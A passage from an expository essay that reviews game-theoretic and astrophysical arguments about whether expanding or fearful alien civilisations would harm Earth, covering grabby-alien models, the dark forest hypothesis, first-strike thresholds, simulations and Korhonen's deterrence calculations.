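| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 3,100 |
| The output of a galaxy | 10³⁶ | about 5,300 |

The last row is physically impossible. Our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so even a ship travelling at the speed of light could not reach most of the galaxy's stars within 5,300 years. Once a civilisation depends on new stars for its growth, the speed of light limits how fast it can grow. If its frontier moves outwards at a constant speed, the volume it has settled after t years is proportional to t³, so its annual growth rate is about 3/t, which is 1% in year 300, 0.1% in year 3,000 and 0.003% in year 100,000.

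Expansion could continue even if growth slowed. Bostrom considered an agent that cares less about resources the later they arrive, and concluded that it would keep expanding. It would also care less, by the same factor, about the resources used to launch later probes, so each probe would remain worth sending.

A civilisation that kept growing at 1% a year, a rate most governments would consider low, would need all the energy from its star within about 3,000 years, which is less time than recorded history covers. This is not a forecast. No economy has grown for anything like that long without a break, and a civilisation might decide that it had enough or find ways to live better without using more energy.

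### Whether anyone would come for Earth

Stephen Hawking imagined aliens as nomads who had used up their own planet and were looking for others to conquer. George Michael, writing in the magazine Skeptic (2011), replied that Earth has nothing a star-faring civilisation lacks. It would have no use for oil, and hydrogen, the likely fuel for its reactors, is among the most abundant elements in the universe. It could mine minerals without resistance in its own planetary system or a nearby one, whereas carrying them home from Earth would be absurdly expensive. If it needed somewhere to live, it could make a closer planet habitable, and if it wanted starlight, it could use stars much bigger than the Sun.

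Michael also rejected Hawking's comparison with Columbus. The gold and land that the Spaniards wanted were scarce, and both sides could get them only on Earth.

These are good reasons not to expect aliens to cross many light years, plunder Earth and take the loot home, but they are much weaker when applied to an expanding civilisation. Settlers at its frontier would use materials where they found them, and would reach the Sun from a neighbouring star because it was the next one along. They would take inhabited systems along with empty ones, so Earth's lack of anything special would not protect it. Similarly, people who dam a river flood the valley's villages along with its fields, even though they want nothing from the villages.

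Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss a similar claim by the physicist Frank Tipler, who wrote that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. In their model, having plenty elsewhere gives an agent no reason to pass over a region that yields more resources than it takes to exploit. Abundance would be a reason if the agent could exploit only some regions, which may well be the case early in an expansion. Settlers with a thousand star systems in reach might start with the uninhabited ones, but that would only delay their arrival here.

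An expanding civilisation could spare Earth and give up very little. Our planet catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light and has about a 330,000th of the Sun's mass, so settlers could take nearly everything else in the solar system and still leave us our planet and our sunlight. But they would need at least a little goodwill towards us to make that exception. If they surrounded the Sun with collectors and gave no thought to Earth, it would freeze without their ever landing on it.

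Newman and Sagan suggested in 1983 that travellers may have deliberately bypassed the solar system because intelligence was evolving here. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes the usual objection that everyone who settles the galaxy would have to keep to the same policy. That would be hard to arrange when a message takes up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

### Whether fast expanders last

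Expansion might also be self-defeating. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that our failure to observe alien civilisations does not show that we are alone. In their view, it rules out only civilisations that keep growing exponentially or nearly so, and such growth may be unsustainable for any civilisation.

Haqq-Misra and Baum draw their evidence from Earth. Populations that grow exponentially tend to use up resources faster than nature replaces them, and some have collapsed as a result. Their main example is Easter Island, though geneticists have since disputed that a collapse took place there. Other societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, are just as intelligent and have not grown in this way. Alien civilisations may have grown slowly from the start, or slowed down in time to avoid collapse. They may also have spread across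 the galaxy and collapsed, leaving what Haqq-Misra and Baum call a "graveyard civilization".

If they are right, greedy civilisations tend to be filtered out, as Sagan argued violent ones are. The civilisations left to meet would mostly be slow expanders with no urgent need for our star. Baum and colleagues point out that slow expanders could still send us messages long before they reached us.

However, a civilisation can cross the galaxy without growing exponentially. If its frontier moves at a steady speed, after 100,000 years it is growing by only 0.003% a year, which is slower than the growth of almost any society that people would call unsustainable. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses a civilisation that allows exponential growth at its frontier but limits growth wherever resources run short, which would mostly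 be deep inside its territory. If settlers can do that, the lack of visible aliens is as puzzling as before.

A collapse might also come too late to help anyone in the way. A frontier moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take about a million years to cross the galaxy, and it could keep advancing after the worlds behind it had collapsed. Self-copying machines might keep spreading without their makers.

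The sustainability solution also has to hold for almost every civilisation, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. Kipping reports that some astronomers call this type of explanation the "monocultural fallacy", since it requires everyone to behave the same way. Haqq-Misra and Baum present their solution as a possibility that the Fermi paradox can't rule out. It is more convincing as a possibility than as a reason to expect that anyone who arrives will be restrained.

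### Looking for expanders in the sky

Astronomers can test the resource motive to some extent. A civilisation that captured most of its star's light would have to release the energy as heat, so the star would look faint in visible light and bright in infrared. If a civilisation did this across a galaxy, the whole galaxy would look that way. Astronomers have found no such galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) concludes from the G-HAT survey, which searched for galaxies dominated by waste heat, that conspicuous civilisations of Kardashev's Type III are rare or absent.

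The Sun and its planets are intact, even though a civilisation could have crossed the galaxy many times since Earth formed. This is strong evidence against any long-established civilisation in the Milky Way that keeps expanding and uses up whatever it reaches.

The absence of attacks on Earth does not show that nobody out there is hostile, because Earth would be equally untouched if expanders were ruthless but extremely rare. Michael cites the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who thought it did show this. The silence makes it less likely that a superior agent will reach us, but barely changes how likely one would be to harm us if it arrived.

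Kipping worked out how rare expanders must be. He assumed that each galaxy has a small, constant chance λ per unit of time of producing a "seed", such as the first self-copying probe, from which a front spreads in every direction at speed u. In a simplified universe that isn't itself expanding, the expected number of seeds that could have reached a given galaxy after a time T is

X = λT + (π/3)nλu³T⁴,

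where n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The first term stands for seeds from the galaxy itself and the other for seeds from elsewhere. The chance that no seed has reached the galaxy is e^(−X), so the filled share of the universe is 1 − e^(−X).

Kipping then allowed for the expansion of the universe and assumed that the first seeds appeared 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. With fronts moving at a tenth of the speed of light, half of the universe would be full today if just one galaxy in a million had ever produced a seed. With fronts close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Only ten times as many seeds would take the universe from half full, when X is 0.69, to 99.9% full, when X is 6.9.

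Either such expansions are extremely rare or we live in one of the gaps they have left. Our existence does not show which is true, because Kipping assumes that a filled region stops producing observers, so observers like us can arise only in the gaps. He would not count settlers who spread everywhere but left living planets alone as an expansion, so his calculation limits only the number of harmful expansions.

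### Grabby aliens

Harmful expanders could still be common far away. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modelled "grabby" civilisations, which all spread at the same speed, visibly change the space they control, lose it only to one another, and prevent civilisations like ours from arising inside it. The model's three parameters are how steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time, how long such civilisations typically take to appear, and how fast they spread.

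The estimate of the rise comes from the idea that life has to pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. If there are n steps, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to tⁿ. With six steps, life on a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them.

Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the fact that, on a planet where all the steps succeed, each step and the time left over at the end should have about the same average length. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion of those left, which points to 3.9 steps, since 5.4/(3.9 + 1) ≈ 1.1. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which points to 12.5 steps. They settle on six as a cautious middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

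They use humanity's own date to estimate when grabby civilisations typically appear. They assume that humans have some chance of starting one within about ten million years, which makes the present a reasonable sample of when such civilisations begin. This works even if our descendants choose to stay at home, because it requires only that they could have expanded.

Hanson and colleagues' main argument for the model is that it explains why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars will last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times longer. Since life on long-lived planets has a far better chance of passing the hard steps, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that arises in empty space has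 to arise early, which would explain why humans did.

The speed estimate relies on a selection effect. If a civilisation starts to expand at a distance d, its light reaches us after a time d/c and its frontier after d/s, where c is the speed of light and s is the speed of the frontier. We can see it coming only between those two times, a period of d/s − d/c. The table gives this period for a civilisation that starts a billion light years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

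| Frontier speed | Its light arrives after | The frontier arrives after | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1 billion years | 10 billion years | 9 billion years |
| 50% of light speed | 1 billion years | 2 billion years | 1 billion years |
| 90% of light speed | 1 billion years | 1.1 billion years | 0.1 billion years |

If expanders were slow, most young civilisations would see at least one in the sky, and its territory would usually look larger than the full Moon. If they are fast, a young civilisation sees nothing until shortly before the frontier arrives. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanders spread at more than half the speed of light. Seeing none is therefore good evidence against slow or nearby expanders, but weak evidence against fast ones far away.

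Using all three parameters, they estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Vidal and colleagues report a similar scale for Olson's related models, with such civilisations around a billion light years away.

This would make a hostile reply to a radio message very unlikely. If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for each grabby one before we could expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. To expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to be above ten million, assuming that quiet civilisations last a million years. Hanson and colleagues find such ratios depressing because they imply that a civilisation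 at our stage almost never expands.

The model does not cover motives. Hanson and colleagues argue that species and cultures on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory whenever they could, and that those that did left more descendants, whatever individuals wanted. Even if only a tiny fraction of civilisations expand like this, they could end up with most of the universe. Hanson and colleagues also leave open whether grabby civilisations fight when they meet or agree on borders.

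The hard steps are the weakest part of the model. In 2025 Mills and colleagues argued that the major steps in evolution may not have been improbable, and may have had to wait until Earth's environment was ready for them. If so, humans may not be early, and the main reason to believe in grabby civilisations disappears. Kipping cites this criticism as a reason to prefer a simpler model, and his own has no hard steps. His model can't be used to show that expanders exist, only to estimate how quickly they would fill the universe if they did.

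Another objection to the model is that we do not live in a grabby civilisation. Civilisations that own millions of galaxies would presumably contain far more observers than the young planets they have not yet reached. If we reason as though we were chosen at random from all observers, we should therefore expect to live in one. Supporters of the model have to say either that such civilisations contain few observers or that we happen to be exceptions.

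*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* challenges the assumption that expansion is easy to see. If machines spread through space without capturing the light of whole stars, astronomers could miss them, and the lack of a visible frontier would be much weaker evidence that nothing is expanding. The paper recommends searching for faint signs of technology and for artefacts in the solar system, and mentions a proposal to look for such artefacts in photographs of the Moon. Hanson and colleagues also allow that grabby civilisations might change the look of their territory only slightly. In that case, they may be expanding more slowly than estimated, and their borders might appear in the sky as long circular arcs.

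Quiet expansion, however, fits poorly with the strong form of the resource motive. If Bostrom is right, an agent with this motive would keep acquiring matter and energy as long as they were easy to get, so it would not let most starlight escape into space. An expanding civilisation that takes less is harder to detect, but it is also less likely to take anything we need.

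## The case for striking first out of fear

A civilisation could attack us out of fear, even if it were not warlike and wanted nothing we have. Two parties that both prefer peace may still fight if each fears that the other is about to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called it "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he guesses this.

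Political scientists call this a Hobbesian trap. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common ruler attack each other partly out of distrust, because striking first seems the best way to stay safe.

In 1983 David Brin listed "deadly probes", self-copying machines that track down and destroy new civilisations, among the possible explanations for why we have not heard from aliens. In Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski's novel *The Killing Star* (1995), aliens devastate Earth with projectiles travelling near light speed because they think a species that can build fast starships is too dangerous to leave alone. An encyclopedia article on a later novel, *The Dark Forest*, also mentions a 1971 story by Stanisław Lem and Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987) as forerunners.

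### Liu Cixin's argument and what it leaves out

The dark forest hypothesis, named after the Chinese writer Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, holds that civilisations hide, and destroy those they detect, because they cannot verify one another's intentions. Liu compares them to armed hunters in a forest at night, who try to make no noise and shoot whoever they find.

Liu's characters start from two axioms: survival is a civilisation's primary need, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. They add two ideas. The "chain of suspicion" is the burglar's problem on a larger scale. Even if we are both peaceful, I can't be sure that you are, or that you believe I am, or that you know I believe you. The "technological explosion" is the possibility that a backward civilisation will advance suddenly, so one that looks harmless today may be deadly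 by the next time anyone observes it.

Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026) rebuilds this argument as a mathematical game and checks the formal claims in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true of the universe.

The two axioms turn out to be too weak. Ou points out that two civilisations could accept both and still live in peace if they could verify each other's goodwill, if some third power enforced treaties, if strikes nearly always failed, or if they dealt with each other often enough to build up cooperation. The conclusion therefore needs five added conditions:

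1. No authority can enforce agreements between civilisations.
2. Nobody can verify a stranger's intentions, because friendly and hostile civilisations can send identical messages.
3. Messages travel no faster than light, so news is always old and exchanges are rare.
4. A civilisation's technology may leap ahead in less time than a message and its answer take.
5. In at least some circumstances, striking first improves the attacker's chance of survival.

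The mathematics does not use the axiom about growth and finite matter. Competition for resources might make civilisations more afraid of each other, but the argument from fear does not depend on it.

The third condition is a matter of degree. Suppose two neighbours each gain 3 points a round from peace, 4 from striking a peaceful neighbour and 1 when both strike, and each would respond to any attack by attacking in every later round. Ou finds that peace can last if the yearly rate at which they discount the future, multiplied by the round-trip delay in years, is at most ln((4 − 1)/(4 − 3)), or about 1.1. Civilisations that discount by 1% a year could stay at peace up to about 55 light years apart. At 0.01% a year, the limit is about 5,500 light years. More patient civilisations can therefore keep the peace over much greater distances, but only if the victim of a first attack would survive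 to retaliate.

### When striking is better than waiting

Suppose two civilisations have located each other. Let r be the chance that the other side strikes, q the chance that a strike succeeds, K the cost of launching one, and M the loss from extinction. A civilisation that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its expected loss is

r × q × M.

A civilisation that strikes pays K. If its strike fails, which happens with probability 1 − q, it has revealed itself, and Ou assumes that the target hits back with the same chance q of success. The expected loss is

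(1 − q) × q × M + K.

Striking is better when the second loss is smaller than the first. Dividing both by qM gives the threshold:

r > 1 − q + K/(qM).

If extinction is so bad that M is much larger than K, the last term is close to zero and the threshold falls almost to 1 − q, but never below it. A failed strike also risks extinction, so raising M makes both choices worse. Even when survival is at stake, then, not every fear justifies a strike, though people often assume otherwise.

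Two cases show how much depends on q. In both, M is very large and 5% of civilisations strike regardless of what anyone else does. Ou counts in this 5% both civilisations that are hostile now and those that become a threat before anyone can check on them. If 1% are hostile and each of the others has a 4% chance of becoming dangerous, the total is 1 − (0.99 × 0.96), or just under 5%. Ou admits that this also assumes any civilisation that becomes able to destroy others is willing to do so.

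| | Strikes succeed 90% of the time | Strikes succeed 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fear needed to justify a strike | 10% | 70% |
| Chance of dying if I strike | 9% | 21% |
| Chance of dying if I wait and only the 5% strike | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance of dying if I wait and everyone strikes | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of dying if I wait and the other 95% are as likely to strike as not | 47% | 16% |

Each column has two equilibria. A civilisation is safer holding back if all the others hold back, and safer striking if they all strike. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will stay at his post. All the civilisations would be better off if they all held back, but none can be sure that the others will.

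The last row shows which choice is risk-dominant, meaning better when the other party is equally likely to strike or wait. When strikes succeed 90% of the time, waiting carries a 47% chance of death and striking 9%, so striking is risk-dominant. At 30% success, the chances are 16% and 21%, which makes restraint risk-dominant. The two risks are equal at 47.5% success. Above 95%, fear of the 5% alone justifies a strike, and restraint stops being an equilibrium.

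Players can be expected to make the risk-dominant choice. Suppose each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of q. A civilisation whose estimate lies on the borderline between striking and waiting can't tell whether the other's estimate is a little higher or lower, so it treats the two as equally likely. The risk-dominant choice is defined as the better one in that position. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proved in 1993 that small errors of this kind lead players to the risk-dominant choice, and Ou confirmed in Lean that their result holds for this game.

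Evolution also favours striking first, at least in a simple model where more successful strategies spread. If strikes succeed 90% of the time, striking takes over once about 5% of the civilisations that have a choice have adopted it. If they succeed 30% of the time, that threshold rises to about 68%.

The threshold formula gives an attacker the same expected loss whatever the other side does. This assumes that the attacker's weapon arrives before the other side launches its own, which looks doubtful between stars. A weapon sent to a planet 50 light years away takes more than 50 years to arrive. Destroying the planet does not stop weapons its inhabitants have already launched, so a first strike protects only against later attacks. The case for striking is therefore weaker against an enemy that may already have fired than against one that may become dangerous in a few centuries.

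### How far suspicion feeds on itself

Readers of the novel often conclude that the chain of suspicion must end in certainty. If 5% of civilisations are dangerous, you see a 5% chance that I am. You might then strike out of fear, which gives me more reason to fear you. If we treat a 5% fear as a 5% chance of striking, my estimate of the chance that you will attack rises from 5% to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.05) = 9.75%. The next round raises it to 14.3%. It passes 50% after 13 rounds and 90% after 44, and continues to approach 100%.

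The arithmetic is right, but Ou shows that the conclusion depends on treating fear and the chance of striking as the same number. The two are equal only if the levels of fear at which civilisations strike are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with some ready to kill at almost no provocation. If every civilisation has a threshold of 10%, none of them strikes at a 5% fear, and the chain goes no further. If strikes succeed 97% of the time, the threshold is 3%, and the same 5% fear makes them all strike immediately. (An earlier version of Ou's article also treated the two numbers as the same, which a September 2026 revision corrected.)

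The chain can stop partway if civilisations differ in how much fear it takes to make them strike. Suppose 5% are hostile from the start. Of the peaceful ones, a fifth are nervous enough to strike at a 3% chance of being attacked, and the rest strike only at 40%. The nervous ones raise the danger to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.2) = 24%, which is too low to provoke anyone else. In this example, the nervous minority adds almost four times as much danger as the civilisations that were hostile from the start.

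### Whether talking would help

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that the two sides couldn't escape this fear by telling each other that they mean no harm, because exchanging signals would never amount to communication. They draw on the view in philosophy of language that words get their meaning from how people use them in a shared setting. Someone who lands among strangers can learn their language by pointing at things and watching what they do. The recipient of an interstellar message has no shared setting with the sender and can't ask questions and get answers within a useful time.

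They conclude that contact could push both sides into the Hobbesian trap, where the risk-dominant choice is to attack. *First Attack, Final Offensive* reports that they borrowed the underlying game from the Cold War, with the United States and the Soviet Union as its players and war as the risk-dominant outcome. They did not advise humanity to strike first, writing that this conclusion "might be premature", but they warned that the location of an alien civilisation would be dangerous information because anyone who learned it could easily make contact. Jebari was more hopeful in a later paper with Asker, *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024), which argues that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest many unseen ones, and perhaps some mechanism that keeps them from attacking.

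Solving the translation problem would not remove the fear. A hostile civilisation can say "we come in peace" as easily as a friendly one, so hearing this should not change the estimate of danger. A gesture could be convincing without any language if a hostile civilisation would be unwilling to make it. Ou works out when this is possible. Suppose either kind of civilisation gains 10 from being trusted, but a friendly one loses 6 by giving up its weapons and a hostile one loses 15, because it had planned to use them. Only the friendly one will disarm, so disarming proves goodwill. If the hostile one lost only 8, it would disarm too, and disarming would not prove goodwill.

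Disarming would reassure a civilisation around another star only if that civilisation could see the disarmament and rule out hidden weapons. Disarming would also leave a friendly civilisation exposed to everyone else. These are serious practical obstacles, but the strict version of the dark forest requires a stronger claim, that no message could ever carry information about intentions.

### Why hiding needs less than striking

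A civilisation that has not yet met anyone has to choose between broadcasting and keeping quiet. Ou finds that keeping quiet is better when

(extra chance of detection) × (extra chance of destruction once detected) × M

is greater than the benefits of contact plus the cost of hiding.

Suppose broadcasting raises the chance that someone detects us by 1 in 1,000. If 5% of civilisations strike regardless and their strikes succeed 30% of the time, detection brings at least a 1.5% chance of destruction, even if everyone else is peaceful. Broadcasting then adds at least a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of destruction, so hiding is better if extinction is more than about 67,000 times as bad as losing the benefits of contact and having to hide. Someone who counts all future generations could easily judge extinction to be that bad.

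This calculation works even at a success rate of 30%, where striking first is a bad bet. It doesn't rely on the chain of suspicion, only on a few civilisations being hostile and some increase in the chance of detection. So if strikes usually fail, civilisations still have good reason to hide but little reason to attack the ones they find, as Ou points out.

The case for hiding is better supported than the case for striking first, but it also has weaknesses. Some defenders of METI argue that Earth is already easy to detect, in which case a broadcast adds little to the danger. The case for hiding also rests on the assumption that the benefits of contact are small compared with survival, which would be wrong if contact could save us from another cause of extinction.

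Navarro and Pereau's *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (*Games*, 2026) also finds that hiding is the safe choice. It treats episodes from Liu's trilogy as separate games. In the survival game, as *First Attack, Final Offensive* summarises it, two civilisations know of each other and suspect that others exist, and any civilisation that reveals its position invites destruction. Remaining hidden is then a strictly dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the other side does. But the game assumes that someone will destroy a revealed civilisation, so it can't show whether anyone would want to.

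In another of their games, many civilisations discover the same planet. Each wants it destroyed but would prefer that another civilisation carry out the strike. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If c is the cost of striking and v is the value of having the planet destroyed, the chance that at least one civilisation strikes approaches 1 − c/v as the number of civilisations grows.

In equilibrium, each civilisation must be indifferent between striking, which gives it v − c, and leaving it to the others, which gives it v times the chance that one of them strikes. The chance that none of the others strikes must therefore be c/v. If c is a tenth of v and 100 civilisations know about the planet, each has only about a 2.3% chance of striking, but the planet has a 90% chance of being destroyed. A young civilisation could therefore be in great danger even if nearly all its neighbours would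 probably leave it alone. In the game, however, every civilisation wants the planet gone. If most would rather it survived, there are far fewer possible attackers.

### Letting simulated civilisations decide

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated two civilisations that each try to survive. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1 that rises along an S-shaped curve. A higher level lets it observe and attack targets further away. At every step, one civilisation, picked at random, can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys any weaker target within reach and fails against a stronger one. A civilisation loses 1 point if it is destroyed. A "selfish" civilisation loses nothing by attacking, while a "weakly universalist" one, which would rather not kill, loses 0.1 points.

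They also varied how deeply each civilisation reasons about the other. A first-level reasoner assumes that the other acts at random, while a second-level reasoner assumes that the other is a first-level reasoner with aims of its own. The most relevant experiments put a stronger civilisation next to a weaker one that might overtake it.

| Type of civilisation | What the stronger one believes about the weaker one | How often the stronger one attacks |
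|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | Either level of reasoning | Always |
| Both weakly universalist | It acts at random | More often the surer it is that the other will overtake it |
| Both weakly universalist | It acts rationally and is weakly universalist | Never |
| Both weakly universalist | It acts rationally but has a 50% chance of being selfish | Up to about 23% of the time |

The last two rows differ only in what the civilisations know about each other. Both sides dislike killing in each case, but doubt about the other's motives is enough to produce some attacks. Doubt also makes the weaker civilisation more cautious: it hid 31–50% of the time, compared with at most 8% without doubt.

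The 23% figure is very imprecise, with a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points either way. The evidence that some attacks occur is stronger than the evidence for how often they occur. In the four settings where the stronger side was surest that the other would overtake it, it attacked between 14% and 23% of the time, but it never attacked in the matching runs where doubt was absent.

The paper's results are mixed, although its title suggests that thinking harder about others makes the trap worse. A weakly universalist civilisation sometimes attacked when it thought its neighbour acted at random, but stopped when it understood that its neighbour was rational and had no reason to attack a weaker party. Deeper reasoning led to peace when motives were known, and fear returned only when they were uncertain.

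Kuusela and Roy acknowledge that the civilisations in their model always act rationally, can't communicate, and know where the others are. Attacks and observations also happen without delay. Instant attacks favour the attacker because the target has no time to grow stronger before the weapon arrives.

Ou's simulations include light-speed delays. In one model, the survivors among 100 civilisations pass on two habits, whether to broadcast and whether to strike those they find. A tenth of the civilisations are hostile, and strikes succeed 70% of the time. Over 3,000 steps, the share that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5% in each of twelve runs. The share that strike also fell, to at most 2%, although striking is risk-dominant under the theory at this success rate.

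The theory went wrong here because it assumes that both sides have found each other. In the simulation, attackers mostly killed civilisations that had not noticed them and posed no immediate threat. They risked a failed strike and revealed their position, yet rarely stopped anyone who was about to attack. Striking persisted only when hostile civilisations were common, strikes succeeded 95% of the time and nobody else could see the strikes.

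### Would a much stronger agent be afraid?

The argument from fear is hard to apply to superior agents, because the symmetrical game describes two equals. The householder fears the burglar because the burglar has a gun. An agent that we could never harm would have no such reason to attack us.

We can adapt the threshold by giving the two sides different chances of success. Let s be the chance that the stronger side's strike succeeds and w the chance that the weaker side's does. The stronger side then loses r × w × M on average if it waits and (1 − s) × w × M + K if it strikes, so striking is better when

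r > 1 − s + K/(wM).

Suppose s is 99.9% and striking is a millionth as bad for the stronger side as extinction. If w, the weaker side's chance of destroying the stronger, is one in a million, the last term is 1, and since r can't be more than 1, the stronger side never has reason to strike. If w is one in a thousand, the threshold for r falls to 0.2%, and even a very small fear would justify an attack. Superiority reduces the danger from the weaker side, but it also makes a strike safer and probably reduces the resources it takes. The objection therefore holds only if the stronger side is practically invulnerable, not merely far ahead.

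Ou's other simulation reproduces this pattern. Its civilisations grow, occasionally make a sudden fivefold advance, learn from the strikes they see, and use the formulas to make decisions. The figures below are for the civilisations that are not hostile.

| Target's capability compared with the attacker's | Share of those found that the attacker strikes |
|---|---|
| At least five times smaller | 68% |
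| Two to five times smaller | 60% |
| About equal | 1% |
| Larger | 0% |

Equals left each other alone because a failed attack would bring dangerous retaliation. Strikes on the weak almost always succeeded and brought only feeble retaliation, so the attacker risked almost nothing. Only 13% of new civilisations lasted 100 steps. When all the hostile civilisations were removed, the others still struck 37% of those they found, compared with 36% before. That figure dropped to 1% when Ou raised what an attacker would lose by striking from 0.05% to 5% of what it would lose by going extinct. So even a small moral reluctance to kill could protect the weak in this model, if it weighed as much as that 5% loss.

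Liu answers the objection by arguing that the weaker side may not stay weak. In his trilogy, an alien fleet needs about four centuries to reach Earth, and its commanders fear that humans will overtake them on the way. Observers 500 light years away now see Earth as it was in the 1520s, before the invention of the telescope. If they launched a weapon today at almost the speed of light, it would reach a civilisation a thousand years more advanced than the one they had seen. If capability grew 2% a year, it would multiply about 400 million times over that period. In the simulation, sudden advances raised the rate of first strikes from 18% to 36%.

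The strength of this reply depends on how unpredictable progress is. Ou measures the gap between the weaker side's expected capability and a lethal one on a logarithmic scale, and shows that the chance of closing it is at most σ²/c², where c is the gap and σ is the standard deviation of the surprises in growth. If the weaker side would be expected to still be a billion times too weak, c is about 20.7. With σ at 3, meaning that growth typically misses expectations by a factor of about 20, the chance is at most about 2%, and could be far lower. For a neighbour only a thousand times too weak, c is 6.9 and the upper limit rises to 19%.

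An agent that can send a weapon to another star can probably send a probe instead, to watch the weaker side rather than kill it. A probe in the solar system would see a sudden advance within hours rather than centuries. It could carry a weapon and use it only if it saw a threat. This would remove most of the uncertainty behind the dark forest argument, although the agent would have to trust that the weaker side would never find and disable the probe.

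Humans were in a similar position after the Second World War, when many people in the United States, as Kuusela and Roy mention, called for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949 and good reason to expect its advantage would not last, but it did not attack. Fear of a rising rival won the idea serious supporters, but Americans also had to weigh the losses a war would bring, moral objections and the hope of living with the Soviet Union as an equal.

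## The case for restraint from retaliation, witnesses and trade

An agent able to destroy us might still decide that attacking was against its interests. Its victims might survive and retaliate, another civilisation might see the attack and respond, and the agent would lose the chance to trade with anyone it killed. The first two risks would deter only an agent that someone could harm. The prospect of trade could restrain even an invulnerable agent, but only if we had something it couldn't get more easily by force.

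### What an attacker has to get right

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, applied Cold War lessons to civilisations around different stars. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither superpower would attack if the other could still destroy it afterwards. He considered an alien civilisation that attacks without provocation because humanity might one day threaten it, and assumed the worst case, in which neither side can prove that it wants peace. He argued that even then, the attacker can't be confident enough of escaping retaliation to risk an attack.

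An attacker would be acting on old information. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. Counting the weapon's travel time, the attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date on impact. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay would be almost 900 years. Korhonen expects humanity to have a permanent foothold in space within a century or two, so by the time the weapon arrived there would be targets the attacker had never seen.

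A civilisation could also misread what it saw. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century captain who approaches a modern seaside resort, notices the sails of the pleasure boats and concludes that his galleon is safe. An advanced civilisation might imitate a backward one as bait, to find out which of its neighbours are dangerous. Korhonen therefore thinks a suspicious listener might mistake a human message for a trap.

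An attacker would also have to worry about survivors, who would know from the attack that they had a deadly enemy. Korhonen writes that 5,000 people could grow back to seven billion in little more than 700 years at 1% a year. It would actually take about 1,400 years at 1%, or about 700 at 2%, but either period is short for an attacker that wanted lasting safety.

Retaliation might require only a single fast object. A one-tonne object at 99% of the speed of light carries about 20 times the energy of the world's nuclear stockpile. Korhonen estimated that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect a large probe approaching at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before it hit.

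Finally, other civilisations might witness an unprovoked attack and have reason to think they could be next. Korhonen suspects that most witnesses would be colonies of the victim or the attacker, since separate intelligent species are probably rare. The attacker's own colonies might turn against it, because they compete with it for the same kinds of planet and could suffer in any retaliation.

To escape punishment, the attacker therefore needs four things to be true:

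1. It has identified all the targets that matter.
2. Its weapons hit them with enough force.
3. The victim and its allies have permanently lost the ability to retaliate.
4. No other civilisation is both able and willing to attack the attacker.

Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities and subtracts the product from 1:

P(punished) = 1 − (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)

| Attacker's confidence in each condition | Chance that all four hold | Chance of punishment |
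|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.6% | 34.4% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| 99.75% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

Korhonen based his estimate of how much risk is enough to deter an attacker on a study of American and Russian weapons, which assumed that the ability to destroy any ten cities was an adequate deterrent. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's population. He concluded that an expected loss of between 1% and 10% of everything the attacker has might be enough. An 18.5% chance of losing its only planet is well above that range. Deterrence weakens as a civilisation spreads to more planets, because the same chance of losing one of ten equally valuable planets is an expected loss of only 1.85%, near the bottom of the range.

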